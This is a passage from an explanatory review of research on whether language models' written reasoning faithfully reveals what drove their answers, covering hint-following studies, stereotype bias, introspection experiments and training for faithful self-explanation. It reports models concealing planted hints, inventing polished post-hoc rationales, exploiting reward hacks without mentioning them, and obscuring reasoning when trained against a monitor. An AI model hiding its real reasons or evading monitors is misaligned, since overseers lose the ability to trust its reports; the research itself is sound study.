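Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer but may still leave out the real cause. In tests from 2026, models often followed a hint planted in a question without saying they had used it. This happened mostly when following the hint took no calculation. Researchers have trained small models to name a factor that changed their answer, but the factors were inserted words and hints, not stereotypes.

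### When a model needs its written reasoning

A chain of thought can help produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) describe two roles for a chain of thought, following a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues. If a task takes more steps than the model can carry out internally before producing the next word, the model has to write the intermediate steps down, where a reader can see them. If the model could have answered at once, the reasoning may only justify an answer the model was going to give anyway.

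The 2023 models usually named the doctor or the nurse straight away, so choosing between them doesn't require written steps. A model that links "she" to nursing could therefore write a paragraph about shift times without mentioning that link.

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models released in 2024 and 2025. Of the chains the experts judged unfaithful, 41.66% were post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps rationalised an answer the model had already reached. Most of the rest had gaps or contradictions between steps. These shares are rough because the experts judged the chains by reading them, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn is a way of rating plausibility rather than faithfulness. The labels still show that a correct answer is a poor sign of faithful reasoning, since 185 of the 389 chains judged unfaithful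 ended in the right answer.

### The same evidence, weighed differently

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, 2023) is the founding study on this subject. One experiment used BBQ questions, in which the text does not settle which of two people the question is about. The researchers asked each question twice, first with a piece of weak evidence about one person, then with the same evidence about the other.

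In an invented example of the swap, a doctor and a nurse speak on the phone before the morning shift. One of them sounds out of breath, and the question is who was late.

| How the model decides | The nurse is out of breath | The doctor is out of breath |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the clue | The nurse, who was hurrying | The doctor, who was hurrying |
| Finds the clue too weak | Can't tell | Can't tell |
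| Assumes that nurses are late | The nurse, who was hurrying | Can't tell, because being out of breath proves little |

Each explanation in the last row is reasonable by itself. A reader can see the problem only by comparing them, because the model treats the same clue as good evidence against the nurse and poor evidence against the doctor. Turpin and colleagues found this kind of shift in the models' written reasoning. The models weighed the evidence in whichever way supported the stereotyped answer and did not mention the stereotype.

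As with the WinoBias sentences containing learner mistakes, the reasoning may well have affected the answer. The reasoning is still unfaithful, because the stereotype determined how much weight the model gave the clue. Putting the reasoning first doesn't make it faithful if the bias has already shaped it.

Turpin and colleagues also planted cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer or sample questions arranged so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. Most later studies have used planted cues like these, which are easier to control than a stereotype.

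### How often reasoning models disclose a hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions given to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

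Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about appeals to an expert:

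| What the hint claimed | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

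DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, almost twice its 2025 figure. The increase is not good evidence of progress, because Young worded the hints more explicitly and the judging criteria were broader.

The models acknowledged the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. The data-science agents behaved similarly when they noted an unclear target while working but left it out of their summaries.

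Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They added a simple hint, a metadata tag containing a wrong answer. They counted how often each model gave that answer without crediting the hint, then subtracted how often it gave the same answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38 for GPT-5.5.

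Complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. Most models followed these hints without disclosing them barely more often than expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but nearly always disclosed them. This supports the idea that reasoning is more revealing when the model needs it to reach the answer. However, some models may have been less likely to follow a hint after working through it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

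A stereotype has more in common with the simple hint, since a model can act on it without calculating anything. It is also harder to point to, because no sentence in the prompt says that nurses are usually women. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested something close to this. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either as a plain summary or as raw material like emails and browsing history. Their measure was

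disclosure rate = (answers that follow the preference and whose reasoning states the decision to do so) / (all answers that follow the preference).

All 15 models had a lower disclosure rate when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when they were given a summary. This may be partly because the raw material was somewhat less clear, but the models could usually identify the preference in it when asked. The rate was also lower when the information came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

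Mayne and colleagues point out that tests with hints depend on models falling for the hint, so these tests will become less informative as models improve. They avoid this problem by measuring how well explanations help an observer predict a model's other answers. With this measure, they reached the same positive conclusion for chains of thought as for explanations written for users.

### Reasoning step by step about WinoBias

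Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, checked whether reasoning removes stereotypes from pronoun choices. For each of 40 occupations, they measured

bias = P(model picks the occupation | "he") − P(model picks the occupation | "she").

If a model picks the nurse in 20% of sentences with "he" and 80% of those with "she", its bias for "nurse" is −60 percentage points. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B's bias, ignoring the sign, averaged 48.69 points on WinoBias sentences where grammar does not settle who the pronoun refers to and 7.30 points on those where it does.

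When the model reasoned before choosing, its average bias fell, but it still leaned towards the same gender for individual occupations. Its biases across occupations correlated at 0.97 or more with those it showed when it merely continued the text.

Reasoning weakened the stereotypes without changing what they were. The correlation would have been exactly 1 even if reasoning had halved the bias for every occupation, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a large reduction. Sivakumar and colleagues tested one small model from 2024 and measured its choices, not whether its reasoning mentioned gender. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison on a reasoning model released in 2026.

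### Can a model find out why it chose?

A model can explain a choice faithfully only if it has information about what caused the choice. It might get this by inspecting its own activations, which researchers call introspection, or guess the cause as an outsider would.

The experiment closest to explaining a choice is by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character gave a random weight wᵢ, from −100 to 100, to each of five features, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher total

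w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where xᵢ is the option's value on feature i. The models saw examples of choices but never the weights.

In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave each feature. The correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training on choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models could not have got their answers from common sense. After the models were trained to report the weights of half the characters, the correlations for the other half were 0.74 and 0.75. These are close to the lower of the averages that Morris, Carlson and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

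A comparable report about a pronoun would state how much the choice depended on gender, word order and the situation. The 2023 explanations did not do this. The practice also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. But the reports described a general policy, not the cause of one answer. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, because learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught them to describe themselves that way.

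Other researchers insert a state into the model and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, while a Claude model processed an unrelated prompt. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey cautions that the models may have invented the rest of what they said about the experience.

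In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore depended on earlier activations as well as on the text, which is evidence that a post-hoc explanation can draw on the original computation. However, the model recovered only whether the word fitted what had been active, not why it had chosen the word. The added pattern also led it to claim, falsely, that it had meant to say "bread".

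Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added a condition in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a topic without altering its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an altered internal state in this condition too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from altered activations.

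Models can nevertheless detect more than the presence of something odd. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text. Three small open models identified the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, so the rates for arbitrary concepts would be lower.

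Results are mixed on whether models have special access to their own ordinary behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and that it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues had models judge whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. Of these tasks, judging grammar is the most similar to explaining a pronoun. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have special access to their own behaviour, but that success on one task does not readily carry over to others.

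*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) reports that a planted "pain" state changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable in its activations, and that the model could learn to name it. Yet when the researchers asked about the state, reports exceeded those in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. The same combination would be troubling with a stereotype, which could influence an answer and be readable from the activations without appearing in the explanation. None of these experiments tested a pronoun choice, and a planted state is an unnatural cause, so they show what models can sometimes report but don't establish how reliable any one explanation is.

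### Training models to name what influenced them

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* tested whether two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, could learn to disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers used the insertion test described earlier, adding a word or a hint to each question. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the question is whether Jordan wants to help or to take credit. The added word is "secretly", so the text reads "secretly stayed late". An insertion counts as influential if it changes the model's answer.

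In one form of training, the models learned to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an insertion had changed their answer. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the correlation between Llama's predictions and the truth rose from 0.036 to 0.664. Half the insertions in the data were influential. If the model also said "yes" half the time, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that it was right in about 83% of cases, since

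correlation = 2 × (share right) − 1.

When asked to explain their answers, however, the models rarely mentioned the insertions they could identify as influential. They often made generic statements, such as that the inserted word did not affect their decision. So a model can have usable information about what influenced its answer and still leave it out of its explanation.

The other form of training did produce disclosure. It used reinforcement learning to reward explanations for mentioning an influential insertion or leaving out one that had no influence. With inserted words, the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, exactly the figures it reports for the yes-or-no training. A match for both models is unlikely, so one pair may be a copying error.

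Training helped mainly with the type of insertion the models trained on. Llama's training with random words carried over slightly to hints, with a correlation of 0.178, but Qwen's did not, and training on hints did not help either model with random words. Training on hints would therefore give little reason to expect a model to disclose a gender stereotype. The researchers also labelled insertions as influential or not before training and did not update the labels as the models changed, so some of the improvement may come from answers changing to match the old labels.

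### Does the reward favour truth or polish?

In the preference training described earlier, a rater who compares two explanations of the answer "the nurse" can tell which is clearer and more convincing, but not which gives the real cause. One explanation might be that "she" refers to the nearest noun, and the other that most nurses are women. If the rater prefers the first because it sounds more objective, training will reward it even if the model actually relied on the stereotype.

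Dhoot and colleagues found some evidence for this worry in OLMo 3, a model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. They used 100 questions with simple hints. The last column multiplies the other two, and is approximate because the researchers adjusted the concealment rate for chance:

| Stage of training | Followed the hint | Concealed it, among those that followed | Followed and concealed |
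|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example replies | 19% | 43% | about 8% |
| Learning from preferred and rejected replies | 15% | 57% | about 9% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 10% | 51% | about 5% |

After the preference stage, the model followed hints less often but was more likely to conceal the ones it followed. Before this stage, it often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata disagreed, and openly switched to the hinted answer. Afterward, it looked for a new argument that led to the hinted answer and presented it as its own, which made its explanations more polished but less faithful.

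However, the overall share of concealed hints barely changed at first and then fell. Concealment was also often only partial, since 57% of the concealed cases after the preference stage still mentioned the metadata somewhere without crediting it for the answer. The result comes from one family of models, and the preference training did not specifically target explanations.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee faithful explanations either. According to Young, the 2025 Anthropic study found that when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues also cite work by Baker and colleagues in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning could make the reasoning obscure while the bad behaviour continued.

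The reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* avoids part of this problem because it depends on whether the insertion changed the answer, not on whether people like the explanation. But the trained models wrote shorter explanations, perhaps to avoid mentioning the wrong thing, and the researchers did not measure how convincing readers found them. The study also counted any appearance of the inserted word or a variant as a mention, which, as noted earlier, would not work for pronouns. No published study appears to have trained the same model once for convincing explanations and once for faithful ones, then compared both qualities.
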